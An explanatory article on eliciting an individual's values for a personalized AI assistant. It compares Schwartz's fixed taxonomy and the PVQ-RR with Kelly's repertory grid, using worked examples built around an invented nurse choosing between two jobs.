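# Eliciting one person's values in that person's own terms, for a personalized AI assistant

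## What a value structure is and two ways to describe one

A personalized AI assistant answers questions and carries out tasks for one person, using stored information about that person. A few facts, such as a home city, an allergy or a job title, are enough for many requests. Advice about choosing between jobs or medical treatments takes more, because the best option depends on what the person cares about. Psychologists have studied what people care about for most of a century, using two approaches. Some score everyone on the same list of values, while others have each person supply the categories, using methods developed in clinics and consumer research.

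Mara, an invented nurse, has two job offers and asks her assistant which to take. One is a senior post on the surgical ward where she already works. She would look after a group of newly qualified nurses, and her patients would go home within two or three days. The other is at a community clinic, where she would work mostly on her own and follow the same patients for months after their operations.

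Suppose the assistant's only note on her values reads "she values benevolence". The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, uses that word for concern with the welfare of the people one is in frequent personal contact with. On the ward those people include a dozen junior nurses who would lean on Mara every day, so the note points, if it points anywhere, to the ward. Now suppose the note reads "she wants to see how her patients turn out". The ward offers almost none of that and the clinic offers a great deal. The advice flips, though both notes may be true of her. (A capable assistant with only the first note might well ask her something further before recommending anything. It would then be starting an interview about her values, with all the difficulties of one.)

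### Values, preferences, goals and norms

A value is something a person treats as important in its own right and uses to judge options across situations. Preferences, goals and norms are easy to mistake for values. A preference is a ranking of particular options as the person understands them at the time, such as Mara's preference for day shifts over nights. A goal is an outcome a person is working towards and can complete, such as Mara's goal of earning a certificate in wound care by June. A norm is a shared expectation about how to act in a given kind of situation, such as the expectation on Mara's ward that nobody resigns just before the winter rush. An assistant should know all of these, but they stop applying when the shifts change, the certificate arrives or Mara moves to another ward, while her values should mostly survive. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values,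 and how do we align AI to them?*, similarly focus on values because preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, and people often adopt goals as strategies for pursuing some value.

This definition joins two traditions that do not fully agree. For Schwartz, values are desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. These goals include security and kindness, which a person can pursue without ever completing. Values differ from norms and attitudes because they are more abstract, while norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. Schwartz also holds that each person's values form an order of priority, which is part of what characterizes that person.

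The philosopher Charles Taylor starts from choice instead. Klingefjord and colleagues summarize his view as saying that values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. In their example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and quiet enough for the two of them to talk properly. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the diner cherishes.

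The formula is handy, but it leaves out part of Taylor's idea. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) explains that Taylor distinguishes weak evaluation from strong. Someone who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry because she feels like it is evaluating weakly. Strong evaluation ranks the desires themselves as more or less worthy, by standards that do not depend on what the person happens to want. Someone who went on eating ice cream while a child drowned would have failed by such a standard, however much he wanted the ice cream. A person can therefore fall short of a value in Taylor's sense, which matters for any assistant that learns from behaviour. If Mara has spent two years avoiding news of former patients because the bad outcomes upset her, her behaviour looks like indifference, but she may see it as a failing. The way to find out is elicitation, which means getting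 a person to express values by asking, rather than inferring them from other behaviour.

The two traditions also differ over how general a value has to be. Schwartz's benevolence covers family, friends and colleagues. Klingefjord and colleagues regard values as highly contextual, and they show that "honesty" can cover several values. One person who prizes honesty attends to the strength of the evidence behind a claim, another to how a listener might misread it, and a third to whether the words feel true to who she is. "Seeing how patients turn out" is narrower than benevolence. If Mara also keeps up with nurses she trained years ago, and would hate to hand over any long piece of work before it was finished, then the phrase expresses something that applies across situations and counts as a value. It doesn't express a value if she wants follow-up only to help her get promoted.

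### Describing one person, or placing her among others

Psychologists call a description nomothetic if it places a person on dimensions common to everyone, and idiographic if it uses categories drawn from that person. The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced the terms in an 1894 address, with a different meaning. According to Lundh (2015), in *The Person as a Focus for Research*, he used them to divide the sciences into those that seek general laws and those that explain particular events, and he put psychology with the first. The psychologist William Stern objected in 1911 that these were two standpoints rather than two kinds of science, and that a researcher might need both in a single study. The present usage owes most to the American psychologist Gordon Allport. According to Robinson (2012), in *Looking Back*, Allport applied the terms to rival ways of studying personality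 in 1937 and hoped that the two would coexist, but they mostly did not.

Allport helped found the study of personality traits but came to think that it missed the individual. His opponent Hans Eysenck treated a unique person as the point where a number of quantitative variables cross. Allport thought such research left out how the parts of a personality work together in one life. He found a similar fault in Stern's proposal to describe individuals one at a time with a long list of attributes, a method that Allport wrote can only "string beads". He also thought that common traits are partly artifacts, since the tester forces the categories on the person, and that people can predict one another without them. People often know what an intimate friend will do, and why, from regularities in that friend's life, without a general theory of human nature.

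Allport also believed the job was manageable. Lundh reports that when Allport asked people to list the essential characteristics of a friend, 90% used between 3 and 10 terms, with an average of 7.2. Allport guessed that the main lines of a personality would usually number between five and ten. This is weak evidence for how long a value profile (the record of a person's values that an assistant acts on) should be, because it concerns personality and comes from people describing others. But it does suggest that a description in someone's own terms need not be very long.

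The standard reply is that individuals cannot be compared without common dimensions. If Mara and a colleague each describe their values in their own words, nobody can say which of them cares more about patients. Allport conceded this, writing that the common-trait approach is the only one possible for comparing people. His former student Robert Holt went further in *Individuality and Generalization in the Psychology of Personality* (1962), arguing that even describing a single person requires general concepts, so a purely idiographic science would have nothing intelligible to report. To name a trait that belongs to Mara alone, a psychologist can invent a word, which no one else will understand, or combine existing words, which all apply to other people too.

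Holt is right about language, but his argument is less of a problem for an assistant than for a science. "She wants to see how her patients turn out" uses ordinary words and would fit many other nurses. It is idiographic because Mara supplied it, and because she brought it up rather than something else. Her assistant has to compare a ward with a clinic, not rank her against her colleague, so it doesn't need common dimensions. Researchers do need them to find out whether a method works across many people.

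Holt also complained, more convincingly, that Allport argued for the study of individuals for decades but produced few methods for doing it. The clinical psychologist George Kelly offered both a theory and a method. His 1955 theory, summarized by Winter (2026) in *Personal Construct Psychology*, holds that people anticipate events through constructs, which are two-ended distinctions such as "exciting" against "dull". Each person's constructs form a unique hierarchy, with some overlap between people, especially those of similar cultural background. Kelly also devised an interview procedure for eliciting these constructs. Statistical support for Allport's view came much later. *Idiographic Traits*, a paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people have unique personality structures, which respond to the situations they meet and stay consistent over time for some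 people but not for all. If the same is true of values, a profile will become outdated sooner for some users than for others.

### Content, weights and links

A value structure consists of a person's values (content), their relative importance (weights) and the links between them. Distinguishing these parts helps because a method can capture one well and another badly.

Content is which values the person has, so "benevolence" and "seeing how patients turn out" differ in content. Weights determine how the person chooses when values conflict. Schwartz (2022) writes that almost any action bears on more than one value, and that the trade-off among the relevant, competing values guides the action. He adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when a choice sets one against another. This makes weights awkward to ask about. Mara may never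 have had to choose between her junior colleagues and her patients' recoveries until the two offers arrived, so if someone had asked her earlier which mattered more, she might have made up an answer on the spot.

Weights also need a point of comparison. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found considerable agreement among people about which values matter more and which less. They argue that the priorities of a group, such as Singaporeans or Americans, are more informative when compared with that common baseline. The same applies to one person. If nearly everyone ranks a value high, Mara's assistant learns little from finding out that she does too.

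Links are the relations between values: one value serves another or gets in its way. In Schwartz's theory, the pattern of links is common to everyone. For example, pursuing achievement tends to conflict with benevolence, because seeking one's own success is likely to obstruct helping others. Samples from 67 nations support this pattern at the population level, but it leaves open how a given person's values are linked. Mara might want to see how her patients turn out because it is the only way to learn whether her judgement was sound, in which case getting better at the job and caring for patients go together for her. Or she might want to stay with people until they are well. Regular hospital reports on former patients could make her happy on the ward in the first case, but not in the second. Her values would have the same content and perhaps the same weight in both cases, but she would need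 different advice.

### How an assistant can hold a value profile

Most current assistants run on a large language model. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a network with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers), which developers train on trillions of tokens (small pieces of text). The model usually writes by predicting one token at a time. Training on general text gives it no information about any particular user. To personalize it, a developer makes the reply depend on data about the user as well as on the question. In symbols, the goal is to find the reply y that maximizes P(y | q, C), where q is the question and C is the user's data. A value profile can be part of C, and there are several ways to include it.

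The simplest is to include the profile in the instructions that the model receives with the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes examples of such instructions. In one version, the assistant should use a memory about the user where it is clearly relevant and not force in unrelated ones. In another, the assistant should always look for a connection and leave a memory out only if it is completely unrelated and including it would mislead. With the second version, the assistant could bring up Mara's patients when she asks for help planning a holiday.

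A longer record can be stored in a memory outside the model, from which software retrieves the entries that seem relevant to each question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory that persists between conversations. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported in June that OpenAI's newer version also updates old memories as time passes. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026), a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries found that the AI had initiated most of them, and that they often included psychological or personal data. Assistants therefore already hold something like value profiles, largely without having asked users for them.

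The remaining route is further training, which changes the model itself. A developer can train a small add-on module for each user, or adjust the model towards replies that fit the user's preferences. Liu and colleagues credit this approach with deeper personalization, but a separate module for every user takes a lot of computing and storage. They also point out that, in the text-based routes, summarizing a user's history into a profile can lose information and retrieval can bring up irrelevant entries. Losing information is a particular danger for idiographic profiles. A summary that shortens "wants to see how her patients turn out" to "caring and patient-focused" describes Mara in the common list's terms instead of her own. Even so, text has one large advantage for values, because Mara can read it and correct any mistakes, which she can't do with a module of trained numbers.

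### Four tests for a method

A method of describing a value structure, whether it uses a fixed list or the person's own words, should pass four tests before an assistant relies on the result.

The first is reliability. If Mara repeats the procedure a month later and little has changed in her life, the content, weights and links should come out roughly the same. Some differences may reflect a real change in her, so low agreement between the two results does not necessarily mean the method is unreliable.

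Burden is the time and effort the method takes and the discomfort it causes her. A three-hour procedure may suit a research volunteer but be useless in a product, because hardly any users would finish it.

An interviewer effect is a difference in answers caused by who or what asks the questions, or by how they ask. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on measuring unsettled values, warns that when people do not know what they want, the questioning procedure can shape the values they express. It may confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or suggest that their views are clearer and more coherent than they are. The chapter contrasts this with the usual assumption that careful questioning is a neutral way to bring out opinions people already have. Someone facing an unfamiliar choice between two jobs could be affected in any of these ways, and an AI interviewer that talks to millions of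 people could push all of them in the same direction.

The last test is whether the profile makes the assistant more useful to Mara, in her own judgement. A profile can be stable, quick to produce and free of the interviewer's influence and still fail this test if it would fit almost any nurse.

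## Scoring a person on a fixed list of values

A fixed taxonomy is a list of values that researchers set in advance and use to score everyone. Although Allport objected to common traits, he and Philip Vernon proposed an early taxonomy of six types of value in 1931. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) describes that list, and the better-known one that Milton Rokeach published in 1973, as more or less arbitrary. Schwartz wanted a less arbitrary basis for his own theory, which is now the dominant one.

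### Rokeach's ranking task

Rokeach, a social psychologist, drew up two lists of eighteen values, one of ends such as equality and one of ways of behaving such as honesty. A respondent ranks the values on each list from 1, the most important, to 18. People consider nearly all values important, so someone rating each value separately can give them all high marks. Ranking prevents this by making the respondent place some values below others.

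Sagiv and Roccas, with Mayan Navon, describe several problems with this method in *Methodological Issues in Studying Personal Values* (2017). Ranking a long list is hard work. Respondents have to choose between values they hold equally dear, and some may order the middle of the list at random just to finish. The scoring also treats the gap between ranks 2 and 3 as equal to the gap between 15 and 16. Evidence on whether ranking or rating works better is mixed. A 1980 comparison found the two about equally good, but a 1996 study found that ratings predicted attitudes better. For *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018), 271 university students completed several value questionnaires, and Rokeach's proved too unreliable to include in the analysis.

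### Ten values, then nineteen, on a circle

Schwartz's 1992 theory starts from three problems that every human group has to solve: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating their dealings with one another, and keeping the group alive and well. He derived ten values from these problems and proposed a rule for how the values relate. Two values are neighbours if one action can serve both, and opposites if serving one usually frustrates the other. Defying authority, for example, expresses both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. The rule arranges the values in a circle when it is applied to every pair.

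The circle has four broad regions, which Schwartz calls higher-order values. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) lies opposite self-transcendence (putting others' interests first). He compares the arrangement to the colour circle, where each hue shades into the next. On this view, the boundaries between values are drawn partly for convenience, and Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his division into ten values was arbitrary.

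Twenty years later, *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values, because some of the original ten obscured useful differences. A single security score, for example, would combine concern for the stability of society with concern for one's own safety. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people with the first concern tended to expect harm from immigration, but the second did not predict that expectation. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first.

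| Region of the circle | Original value | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thought (freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities); action (freedom to decide what one does) |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change |
| Border with self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
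| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance (control over people); resources (control over wealth and goods) |
| Border with conservation | None | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security | Personal (safety around oneself); societal (stability in society) |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up cultural, family or religious customs |
| Conservation | Conformity | Rules (obeying laws and obligations); interpersonal (not upsetting people) |
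| Border with self-transcendence | None | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Nature; concern (justice and equality for all); tolerance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring (devotion to those close to one); dependability (being someone they can rely on) |

Mara's offers can be placed roughly on this map. The clinic would let her work on her own, which serves self-direction–action, and stay with the same patients, which looks like benevolence. Those two regions are neighbours, so it isn't surprising that one job serves both. The ward also serves benevolence, through the junior nurses, and some achievement.

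### The portraits and how to score them

The current questionnaire for the nineteen values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It consists of 57 one-sentence portraits of imaginary people, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives an example: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The bottom two points mean "unlike me" and the other four mark degrees of likeness, because most answers fall in that range and Schwartz wanted finer distinctions there.

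Schwartz took this indirect route because his earlier survey, which had respondents rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives, worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling. The portraits never mention values, so they suit respondents who have not put theirs into words. He has respondents judge how similar the person in the portrait is to them, which keeps their attention on the one goal described. If they judged how similar they are to that person, they might start thinking about the rest of their self-image.

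A raw score for a value is the average of its three ratings. Raw scores are misleading because people use scales differently. One person gives nearly everything a 5 or 6, while another rarely goes above 4. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) points out that rating every item 5 expresses the same priorities as rating every item 3. The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts a person's mean rating over all the portraits from each of their scores.

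Suppose Mara's mean over the 57 portraits is 4.2. Rounded to the nearest half point, her raw scores are 5.5 for benevolence–caring, 4.5 for self-direction–action and 2.0 for power–dominance. Her centred scores are:

- benevolence–caring: 5.5 − 4.2 = +1.3
- self-direction–action: 4.5 − 4.2 = +0.3
- power–dominance: 2.0 − 4.2 = −2.2

Suppose a colleague's scores are all half a point higher. Her raw scores are 6.0, 5.0 and 2.5, and her mean is 4.7. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to every rating, so she also ends up with +1.3, +0.3 and −2.2.

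The +0.3 is easy to misread. It suggests that Mara prizes her independence a little more than most things, which is true. But most people do. Schwartz and Cieciuch report average centred scores for 49 cultural groups, and the median for self-direction–action is about +0.6. Mara is below it. On benevolence–caring the median is about +0.8, so her +1.3 is high even for a value that nearly everyone rates highly. (These medians are a rough guide only. Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against treating their figures as norms.)

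Sagiv and Roccas accept that some people really do attach high importance to more values than others do, and centring removes that difference along with the differences in scale use. Centring also makes each score depend on the others. If Mara raised each of her three caring ratings by a point, her overall mean would rise by 3/57, or about 0.05, and her other eighteen scores would each fall by that amount although she had not changed her mind about any of them. The effect is tiny with nineteen values but large enough to matter with only four broad groups. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that some recent studies criticize centring, so it repeats its tests on raw scores. For advice to one person, losing the overall level of importance seems acceptable, since a choice between two jobs depends mostly on how important the person's values are relative to each other.

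### How dependable the scores are

Internal consistency is how strongly answers to the portraits for one value correlate. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, approaches 1 when people who rate one of the three portraits highly also rate the other two highly. Schwartz and Cieciuch calculated it for 53,472 people who answered in 32 language versions between 2017 and 2020. Alpha averaged 0.70 for the nineteen values, 0.76 for the original ten and 0.84 for the four broad categories of values. Fifteen of the nineteen values exceeded 0.60, a lenient threshold, in at least 41 of the 49 groups of respondents. Humility had the lowest consistency, with an average alpha of 0.47, and exceeded 0.60 in only four groups. Personal security and achievement also had weak consistency.

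Alpha is higher than in older questionnaires partly because of the design. The older questionnaires covered each broad value with deliberately varied items, which lowers alpha, while three similar sentences about a narrow value are bound to produce similar answers. So a high alpha doesn't guarantee that the portraits capture everything a person means by the value.

An assistant needs to know the margin of error on one user's score. The standard formula multiplies the standard deviation of scores across people by the square root of one minus alpha. In the 2012 samples, the standard deviation for a single value was typically about 0.85 on the six-point scale. With an alpha of 0.70, the margin is 0.85 × √0.30, or a little under half a point, for one score and about two-thirds of a point for the difference between two. Mara's caring score is 1.0 above her independence score, so the order is probably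 right, but an assistant shouldn't rely on it heavily. Her dominance score is 2.5 below her independence score, and no plausible error would reverse that order. Scores for the four broad groups are more dependable, but an assistant learns even less about her from "self-transcendence" than from "benevolence".

A person's value scores can also change over time. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) gave the PVQ-RR four times in three years to 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys. Correlations for individual values over the three years ranged from 0.30 for self-direction–action to 0.56 for conformity–rules. Students' whole profiles correlated with their earlier ones at 0.66 on average, but this fell to 0.45 for the distinctive part of the profile, which is what remains after removing the pattern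 most students share. This is a problem for personalization because the distinctive part is what an assistant most needs.

Values look steadier in adults. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people in their twenties, using an earlier questionnaire for the ten values. Correlations between earlier and later scores averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. But over several years, real change and measurement error both lower these correlations, so neither study shows how closely Mara's scores would agree if she repeated the questionnaire next month. Sagiv and Roccas cite a correlation of only 0.55 between benevolence scores from two of Schwartz's own instruments, the portraits and the older abstract survey. That was still far higher than the correlation between benevolence and any other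 value, so both instruments were measuring something in common, but the way researchers ask evidently affects the scores even when the list stays the same.

### Whether the circle holds across cultures

Researchers test the circle with multidimensional scaling, which maps the values so that the more strongly two correlate across respondents, the closer together they lie. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled their 49 groups, all nineteen values appeared in the predicted order. This is impressive, though the prediction drew on earlier data. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues had expected universalism to lie next to self-direction, with benevolence further round, but found universalism and benevolence reversed in all 15 of their samples. The later version of the theory adopts the observed order.

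Individual groups fit less well. When Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's map with the pooled one, all 49 matched well on the first dimension and 40 on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines were clearly off. Respondents in less developed countries distinguished less sharply between ambition, wealth and dominance. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where life is precarious. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found the circle broadly intact, with some values out of place.

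They also tested whether the portraits work the same way in every group. With some adjustment for self-enhancement, each portrait was related to its value about equally strongly in all the groups. This makes it reasonable to compare how a value correlates with other things across countries. It doesn't make average ratings comparable, because people in two countries who care equally about tradition may rate its portraits differently. Most of the samples were also convenience samples, so a claim that Poles value tradition more than Brazilians would need better evidence.

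All these maps come from correlations across people, so Mara could still be an exception who wants both novelty and security.

### What a fixed list does well

The list scores Mara on the same scale as thousands of other people, so an assistant could discover that her +0.3 for independence is on the low side. Mara couldn't have told it that, because she doesn't know how other people would answer. An assistant can also use the circle to make informed guesses. If a user scores high on stimulation, the assistant has some reason to check before recommending the safest pension plan, even if the user has never mentioned risk.

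The scores also predict things outside the questionnaire. According to Sagiv and Roccas, values measured a month or two before elections in Italy and Israel predicted how people voted. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* found that, in its student sample, the PVQ-RR predicted helpful behaviour, mental health and environmental behaviour better than the other two instruments reliable enough to compare.

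Finally, every respondent reads the same sentences, with no interviewer to probe harder on one answer or look pleased at another. The choice of sentences can still influence people, as Sagiv and Roccas showed in an experiment that looked like an ordinary questionnaire. Some participants saw only statements about openness, such as the importance of independence, and others saw only statements about conservation, such as keeping one's family safe. Nearly everyone agreed with the statements they saw, and those in the conservation condition then rated their national identity as more important. The full PVQ-RR guards against this by covering the whole circle of values, but an assistant would lose that protection if it used only the portraits it thought relevant to the question at hand.

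### Equal scores and missing values

Suppose Mara and another nurse have the same nineteen scores, including +1.3 on benevolence–caring. When answering, Mara thought of patients she has nursed, while the other nurse thought of her children and two old friends. The clinic's long contact with patients would appeal mainly to Mara, but the scores don't show this difference.

The designers of these questionnaires have themselves found that people can understand the same item differently. Schwartz and colleagues wrote a portrait about loyalty to measure dependability, then had to move it because respondents apparently took loyalty to mean caring. In the older survey, the item on health landed far from security in 45% of 255 samples. Sagiv and Roccas report that "spiritual life" and "self-respect" also meant different things in different cultures, and that research has focused almost entirely on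 values whose meaning is close to universal. *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes* describes interviews to check that people of varied migration backgrounds understood the sentences in the European Social Survey's version of the portraits the same way. These interviews helped shape the final wording.

These repairs are sensible for an instrument designed for comparison. But they favour items that everyone reads the same way, and the items Mara reads differently may be the ones that a personalized assistant needs.

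Nineteen values capture some of what a single word like "benevolence" misses. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish achievement, which is success in other people's eyes, from mastery for its own sake, which they connect with self-direction. Mara's wish to follow her patients should therefore show up partly as self-direction–thought if she wants to test her own judgement, and as benevolence–caring if she wants to stay with them until they are well. But a high score on self-direction–thought could equally come from a love of chess.

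The other half of the objection is that the results cannot include a value missing from the list. Taxonomists reply that the list omits nothing important. The European Social Survey (2023), in its paper on measuring values, calls the ten values "probably comprehensive" of the major orientations that people recognize across cultures. If values form a continuum, any value a person names must fall somewhere on it, next to values with a similar motive.

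Schwartz accepts that nobody can test conclusively whether his ten values cover every kind of motive, but he offers evidence that they do. Researchers in 18 countries added locally important values that they thought his survey had missed. Each addition correlated with the existing value to which he would have assigned it, and no new kind of motive emerged. Later, however, some items that Schwartz had classed under tradition turned out to measure humility, which his definition of tradition didn't mention. The list had missed humility, although it fell between two of the existing values, as it would if values form a continuum.

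Researchers can also code people's own words into the list. Psychologists have built a dictionary that links words to the ten values and validated it on blogs, Facebook updates and short texts about values. Language models can also do this coding. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) cites work in which a model's labels for the nineteen values matched the human consensus more often than individual annotators' labels did.

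The reply therefore looks broadly right about location, but this evidence is weaker for Mara's purposes than it seems. The 18-country test used values that researchers proposed on behalf of whole cultures, and individuals naming their own might produce more unusual ones. Agreement between coders doesn't settle the question either, since a coder with nineteen labels will usually find one that roughly fits. A stricter test would code values that people had named freely and check whether the codes predicted those people's choices as well as their original words did.

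Coding a person's words into a category also loses detail that can't be recovered from the category's name. A coder could reasonably file both "she wants to see how her patients turn out" and "she wants to bring on the junior nurses" under benevolence–caring, though the two wishes favour different jobs. An assistant would do better to keep Mara's words and attach the label to them, so that it can still use the circle to identify which of her other values might get in the way. This seems technically possible, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who steer a model's advice with PVQ profiles, say that their method could use values elicited from individuals instead.

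## Finding a person's own distinctions with a repertory grid

If an assistant asked Mara outright what she values, she might well say "patients, family, honesty", as many nurses would. George Kelly's repertory grid is a less direct interview procedure that can elicit her own words. Mara compares jobs she knows about, and the interviewer writes down the distinctions she draws between them.

### Why constructs have two ends

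Kelly thought people behave much like scientists. In Winter's account of the theory, they form hypotheses about what will happen and test them. When a hypothesis fails, they either revise it or avoid facing the failure. People build these hypotheses from constructs. If Mara sorts jobs by whether she is "trusted to decide" or "checked on", she will expect any new job to fall somewhere between the two and look for signs of where it falls.

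The second end matters because it determines what the first one means. "Trusted to decide" is about supervision when its opposite is "checked on". If the opposite were "left to cope alone", it would be about support, and might point Mara to a different job. Wozniak, Hare and colleagues (2024), in *Change in self-construal*, interviewed mothers in psychiatric care. Several used the word "relaxed", but some meant the opposite of anxious, some meant easy-going and open-minded, and one contrasted it with feeling threatened.

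A person's constructs are also connected to each other, which can explain choices that look self-defeating. The George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods* describes a client who resists seeing himself as happy rather than depressed because he associates being happy with being superficial. A list of his wishes could include happiness without showing why he resists it.

Yorke (1983) argues in *The Repertory Grid* that distinctions don't always come in pairs, because a person may be unable to think of the contrast or may have several. An interviewer who insists on an opposite may therefore get one that the person has just made up.

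### Mara's grid, step by step

The interviewer and Mara begin by choosing the elements, the things she will compare. The elements should be of one kind, familiar to her, and varied enough to bring out differences. Mara's elements are the senior post on the ward, a ward manager's job, the community clinic, teaching nursing students, agency shifts, and her ideal job.

The interviewer then presents three elements and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Shown the ward, the clinic and teaching, Mara says that in the clinic and in teaching "you see how people turn out". The interviewer asks for the opposite, and she says "they go home and you never hear". For agency work, teaching and the ward, she contrasts "my hours are mine" with "the rota decides". For the manager's job, the clinic and agency work, she contrasts "trusted to decide" with "checked on".

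The wording of the request for an opposite affects the answer. Kelly's original procedure took the second end from how the third element differed. In experiments comparing the two wordings, people asked to name an opposite gave less socially desirable second ends. Mara might have said "treated like an idiot" instead of "checked on", and then nobody would learn much from her preference for the other end.

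Next she marks which end of each construct she prefers. She then rates every element on every construct, from 1 (the opposite end) to 5 (the preferred end).

| Construct | Ward | Manager | Community clinic | Teaching | Agency | Ideal job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how people turn out | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| My hours are mine | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Trusted to decide | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

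She rates her ideal job only 4 for hours. She would like more control than the ward allows, but not the complete freedom of agency work, which comes with a different team every week. Yorke points out that the best place on a construct such as "loquacious–taciturn" may be in the middle, so knowing only which end a person prefers is a crude guide to what they want. Having them rate an ideal element solves this by showing where on the scale their preference lies.

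Sometimes a construct doesn't apply to an element. In *Does religious faith contribute to the preservation of personal value system*, Dvoinin, Kopeyko and colleagues (2025) gave such cases the midpoint of the scale. This keeps the table complete but makes "does not apply" look the same as "halfway between".

### Reading the numbers

The ratings allow two simple calculations. Correlations between rows show which constructs go together. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Over the six elements, the correlations are:

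- seeing how people turn out and being trusted to decide: 0.69
- seeing how people turn out and controlling her hours: 0.21
- controlling her hours and being trusted to decide: 0.05

Distances between columns show which jobs Mara sees as similar. A job's distance from the ideal is the square root of the sum of its squared differences from the ideal on each construct. The clinic differs from the ideal by 0, 1 and 0, so its distance is √1, or 1.0. The ward differs by 3 on all three constructs, so its distance is √27, or 5.2. The distance is 2.2 for teaching, 4.6 for the manager's job and 5.1 for agency work.

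So the clinic looks like a much better offer, provided that the ideal is Mara's own and not her idea of what a good nurse ought to want. *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan's social transition* (Lin, 2026) illustrates why this matters. Among 36 mothers born before 1987, those who saw their public selves as closer to the "ideal mother" tended to be more depressed (the correlation between distance from the ideal and depression was −0.43). Lin suggests that living up to an ideal imposed by others is exhausting.

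### What six elements cannot establish

The correlation of 0.69 between follow-up and trust does not yet show that Mara's values are linked, because with six elements a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the conventional test of statistical significance. A more revealing check is to leave out the clinic and the ideal job, which both have 5s for follow-up and for trust. Over the other four jobs, the correlation is exactly zero.

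More elements would make the correlation more stable but wouldn't explain it. Jobs that let nurses follow their patients may tend to have little supervision. In that case the correlation is a fact about nursing jobs, and Mara could care about follow-up and trust for separate reasons.

The comparison between the two offers is more robust in one way, because the clinic is closer to the ideal than the ward is on all three constructs. The order would therefore stay the same however much weight Mara gave to each. But it depends on which constructs were elicited, and none of the three concerns the junior nurses who would rely on her on the ward. Suppose another triad had produced "I bring on new nurses", and she had rated the ward, teaching and her ideal job 5 and the clinic 1. The clinic's distance would rise from 1.0 to 4.1, and teaching would now be closest to the ideal. The ward would stay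 at 5.2, still behind the clinic, but would overtake it if the new construct counted for more than about 1.6 times as much as each of the others. The grid doesn't include such weights. Used this way, it gives an assistant some of the content of Mara's value structure and a few guesses about the links.

### Principal components in plain terms

Three constructs are easy to compare by eye, but fifteen would give 105 correlations. Principal components analysis condenses them. Each job is treated as a point in a space with one axis for each construct. The first component is the straight line along which the points spread out most. Each later component is the line at right angles to all the earlier ones that captures the most remaining spread. Every component is a weighted blend of the original constructs.

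When the three constructs are rescaled to have equal spread, Mara's first component accounts for 58% of the variation and mostly combines follow-up and trust. The second accounts for 32% and is almost entirely about hours. An assistant could therefore describe how she sees these jobs fairly well with two dimensions instead of three, although combining follow-up and trust is only as reliable as the correlation between them.

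Researchers also use the size of the first component to measure how "tight" a person's thinking is. If one component accounts for nearly all the variance in the ratings, the person is judging all the elements by a single contrast, often something close to good against bad. In Lin's study, 63 mothers rated 12 elements on 10 constructs, and the first component averaged 56% of the variance. Studies commonly count anything above 70% as tight. (Mara's 58% isn't comparable, because with only three constructs the first component can't account for less than a third.) This is useful for an assistant to check before it stores a profile, because ten constructs from a very tight grid may all express the same preference.

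### Which comparisons, and how many

The interviewer's choice of triads can influence the answers. Kelly used this deliberately when he combined a brother, a former friend and a threatening person in one triad, to give clients an opening to talk about threat. In three later samples of 60 to 70 people, two of which compared occupations, the combination of elements markedly affected the constructs people produced. An assistant that always compared the ward with the clinic and agency work might never hear about the junior nurses.

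Choosing triads at random avoids steering Mara, but may show her some jobs much more often than others. Yorke preferred a balanced design in which each element appears equally often. He also reports an experiment by Bender with 60 junior social workers, who tended to produce less important constructs when a triad repeated two elements from the one before. The effect was small, and Bender's measure of importance is debatable, but it is plausible that someone who has just given her best answer about two jobs has little left to add about them. In Yorke's own interviews, a completely new triad often got a stuck person going again.

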